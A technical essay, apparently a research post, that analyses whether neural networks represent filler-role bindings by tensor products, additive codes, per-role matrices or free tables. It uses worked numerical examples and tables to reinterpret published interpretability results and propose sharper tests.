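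A similar argument covers a binary scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, which shuffles the bits of one vector and marks where they differ from the bits of another. If we write the bits as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, marking a difference is the same as multiplying. Each bit of the result is then one entry of the outer product. (Some schemes also round sums back to bits, which isn't a linear operation.)

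**Addition.** Suppose we append a 1 to every filler and role vector. Ann becomes (2, 1, 1) and taller becomes (1, 0, 1). Their outer product has the rows

(2, 0, 2), (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1)

The last column begins with 2 and 1, the vector for Ann, and the last row begins with 1 and 0, the vector for taller. A fixed matrix can select these numbers and add them to get (3, 1), or Ann + taller. The formula therefore includes the additive code f + r, the form that Feng and Steinhardt proposed for binding IDs.

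**Memorization.** The formula can also represent a table that gives every filler-role pair an unrelated vector. The held-out pairs were meant to detect this kind of memorization. The formula can represent any such table if the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too. This independence requires filler vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and role vectors with at least as many as there are roles.

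Several of the experiments meet this condition. For lists of nouns, McCoy and colleagues gave each of 300 nouns a filler vector of 300 numbers and each of 12 positions a role vector of 100 numbers. For simple sentences, they used vectors of 100 numbers for both the 96 words and the three roles. The formula for letter lists fell slightly short, because it used vectors of 20 numbers for 26 letters and 21 positions.

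### Telling the codes apart

The codes differ in what happens when a person moves from one role to another:

| Code | Vector for one pair | Moving people from "taller" to "shorter" | Several pairs added into one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | f + r | The same shift for everyone | Loses the pairing |
| Separate slots | Aᵣf, with a matrix for each role | The same matrix for everyone | Keeps the pairing |
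| Tensor product | W(f ⊗ r) | The same matrix, built from parts that roles can share | Keeps the pairing |
| Free table | An arbitrary vector | A different change for each person | Keeps the pairing |

Suppose that a network uses the tensor product itself, without transforming it further. The matrix for Ann has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) when she is the taller person, and (2, 2) and (1, 1) when she is the shorter one. The matrix for Bob has rows (1, 0) and (3, 0) when he is the taller person, and (1, 1) and (3, 3) when he is the shorter one. Changing from taller to shorter adds a different matrix for Ann than for Bob, but in both cases it copies the first column into the second.

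Now suppose the examples given to a formula include Cal only as the taller person, with the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). Copying the column correctly predicts the rows for Cal as the shorter person, (3, 3) and (1, 1). Adding Ann's shift gives (3, 2) and (1, 1), and adding Bob's gives (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both predictions are wrong. A free table provides no basis for a prediction.

Success on held-out pairs is therefore evidence against a free table but not for multiplication, because an additive code is just as regular and the formula also covers it.

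Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a related test for features that researchers have already found. A network that uses Ax + By would represent the same concept along two directions, which they call echo features. They would consider it strong evidence for this kind of code if one linear transformation matched up many such pairs. But a matrix can map any set of independent vectors to any other vectors. In a model with 5,120 numbers per vector, it could perfectly match up 300 pairs of unrelated directions. To count as evidence, the transformation would also have to work on concepts that the researcher had not used to find it.

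To tell addition from multiplication, it helps to put two pairs in the same vector. For "Ann is taller than Bob", the additive code gives

(Ann + taller) + (Bob + shorter) = (2, 1) + (1, 0) + (1, 3) + (1, 1) = (5, 5)

"Bob is taller than Ann" adds the same four vectors, so it also gives (5, 5). An additive code for several pairs is a bag of words plus the sum of the roles, and this total doesn't depend on the order of the items. The bag-of-words fits therefore also test the additive code. Where they failed on a single vector that had to preserve order, the failure rules out addition.

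The number of dimensions the vectors span also helps distinguish the codes. With 300 nouns in five positions, a free table has 1,500 vectors, which could span 1,500 dimensions, whereas an additive code spans at most 304. A tensor product with 50 numbers for each noun and five for each position spans at most 250. A successful fit with short filler and role vectors therefore rules out many free tables, even without held-out pairs.

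For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues used role vectors of only 50 numbers, although the scheme for syllogisms had 1,772 roles. The vectors that the formula produces for any one word therefore span at most 50 dimensions. The formula's success suggests that the roles have much in common, or that GPT-OSS makes little use of many of the distinctions between them.

### What each result excludes

The table shows the outcome of these tests for the main results. "Slots" means a separate matrix for each role, and "product" includes compressed versions such as circular convolution.

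| Result | Pairs per vector | Compatible codes | Codes that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, standard transformers on letter lists | 1 | Additive, slots, product | Free table, except for interleaving |
| McCoy and colleagues, other small networks on letter lists | Up to 6 | Slots, product | Additive, free table |
| McCoy and colleagues, period vectors | 3 or more | Slots, product | Additive, free table |
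| McCoy and colleagues, GPT-OSS | All tokens so far | Running additive sums, slots, product | Free table, except for arithmetic |
| Zhang and McCoy, text-embedding models | 3 | Slots, product | Additive, free table |
| Zhang and McCoy, probes on language models | 3 | Slots, product, free table | Additive |
| Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, accuracy of the Othello probe | 64 | Slots, product, free table | Additive |
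| Feng and Steinhardt, exchanges of binding IDs | 1 | Additive, some products | Free table, products whose fillers average to zero |
| Dai and colleagues, grid of entities and relations | 1 | Additive, some products | Free table |

The standard transformers in the first row are the least informative about multiplication. Their input for each letter is the letter's vector plus a position vector, so they start with an additive code. Even if they never changed this code, the formula would fit it and predict held-out pairs. McCoy and colleagues left these networks out of constituent surgery because each vector held one pair, so an edit would have replaced the whole vector.

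The binding ID experiments favor addition more directly, for the same reason as Li and Webb's. Feng and Steinhardt swapped two countries' indices by applying the same average shift whichever countries were in the prompt. In a product code, that shift would be zero if the countries' vectors averaged to zero, so the swap would work only if those vectors shared a large component.

GPT-OSS is harder to classify because it can compare several tokens. Suppose that each token's vector adds up the fillers and roles so far:

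- At "Ann", it contains Ann + taller.
- At "Bob", it contains Ann + taller + Bob + shorter.

The second vector alone doesn't show who is taller. But subtracting the first vector from it leaves Bob + shorter, so the two tokens together preserve the relation. This kind of running sum would also allow predictions for held-out pairs.

The edits don't rule out an additive formula either. When the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject, the vector at "polite" could have changed from polite + object adjective to polite + subject adjective. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes on GPT-OSS. One was a bag of words, but none was an additive formula with their task-specific roles. Such a formula would be a valuable control, because if it preserved the model's answers as well as the full formula did, the experiments on GPT-OSS would give no reason to prefer multiplication.

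The evidence against addition is clearest for the period vectors, each of which has to represent a whole list or sentence. But a newly trained decoder was used to read those vectors. In the experiments where GPT-OSS itself had to use the fitted vectors, addition could still explain the results.

### Fixed sentence patterns

Analogies and patching on fixed sentence patterns are weak tests of the internal structure of a pair. Let v(word, role) be an unrelated vector for each word in each role. Changing the subject of "the doctor will see the chef" to "lawyer" then changes the sentence's vector by

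v(lawyer, subject) − v(doctor, subject)

The change is the same for "the doctor will call the pilot", so the analogy holds exactly without any shared parts. The same argument applies to the patches Zhang and McCoy calculate.

Even a plain sum of word vectors satisfies the analogy equation, but it would fail Zhang and McCoy's test, in which they looked for the nearest vector among all the sentences. A plain sum gives "the lawyer will see the chef" and "the chef will see the lawyer" the same vector, so neither would be nearer than the other. Their small recurrent networks passed the corresponding test on lists 99.2% of the time. The analogies can therefore rule out a code that ignores order, but they can't show whether "lawyer as subject" and "lawyer as object" have anything in common.

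### Is the grid a sum or a product?

The grid of Dai and colleagues gives every attribute an entity number and a relation number. If u is the vector for an entity's number and v the vector for a relation's number, the activation at an attribute could have either of these forms:

content + u + v

content + W(u ⊗ v)

The steering experiments fit a sum better than a product. Dai and colleagues calculated the average shift from one relation number to the next and added it to an activation without adjusting the shift for the entity. This raised the score of the expected answer. As with the binding IDs, a product could explain this only if the entities' vectors had a large part in common.

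The grid's neat appearance is weaker evidence. The regression that found it looks for directions that vary along with the entity number or the relation number, and a purely multiplicative part need not vary with either. Take three entities numbered −1, 0 and 1, and four relations numbered −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The products of these numbers are:

| | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
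| **−1** | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Every row and column averages to zero, so the products are uncorrelated with either set of numbers. The regression would not detect a direction that carried only the products, and the other directions could still form a perfect grid.

A direct test would average the full activations in four cells over many texts, so that the particular attributes cancel out, and calculate

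cell [1, 1] − cell [1, 2] − cell [2, 1] + cell [2, 2]

A sum gives zero. A product gives W((u₁ − u₂) ⊗ (v₁ − v₂)), which is generally not zero.

The model may not need a product here, because each attribute has its own token and a sum is enough to represent one cell. If one vector had to represent several cells, a sum would be ambiguous. For example, adding the addresses [1, 3] and [2, 4] gives [3, 7], and so does adding [1, 4] and [2, 3]. If a later token summarized several facts by adding such addresses, the information about which relation went with which entity would be lost.

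### A family of codes

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a successful fit doesn't identify a particular vector symbolic architecture. They don't consider this a problem because they are defending what these architectures all do, which is bind fillers to roles by multiplication and combine the pairs by addition. They leave it to future work to determine which of these architectures networks use.

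This is a reasonable answer to the question of whether a network uses circular convolution or the full outer product. It is less convincing for addition and free tables, which the formula covers even though neither binds by multiplication. For those, the argument has to rely on vectors that hold several pairs and on held-out pairs.

The hypothesis can fail, since many role schemes fitted badly and the formula did poorly on held-out pairs in arithmetic. It is specific enough as a claim that networks build their vectors from reusable fillers and roles, but too broad as a claim about tensor products in particular, because most of the successful tests would have come out the same if each role had its own unrelated matrix. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't rule out separate matrices, because the formula can learn a role's matrix from other words in that role.

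Researchers could tell slots from shared role vectors by withholding almost all examples of one role and measuring how many the formula needs before it works on the rest. With the vector sizes that McCoy and colleagues used for GPT-OSS, a new role vector has 50 unknown numbers and a single activation has 2,880. If the filler vectors and W are already known, one clean example could therefore be enough to find the role vector and predict every other word in that role. If the role is a slot with its own matrix, that matrix has 100 × 2,880 = 288,000 unknown numbers, and finding it would take examples with about 100 different words.
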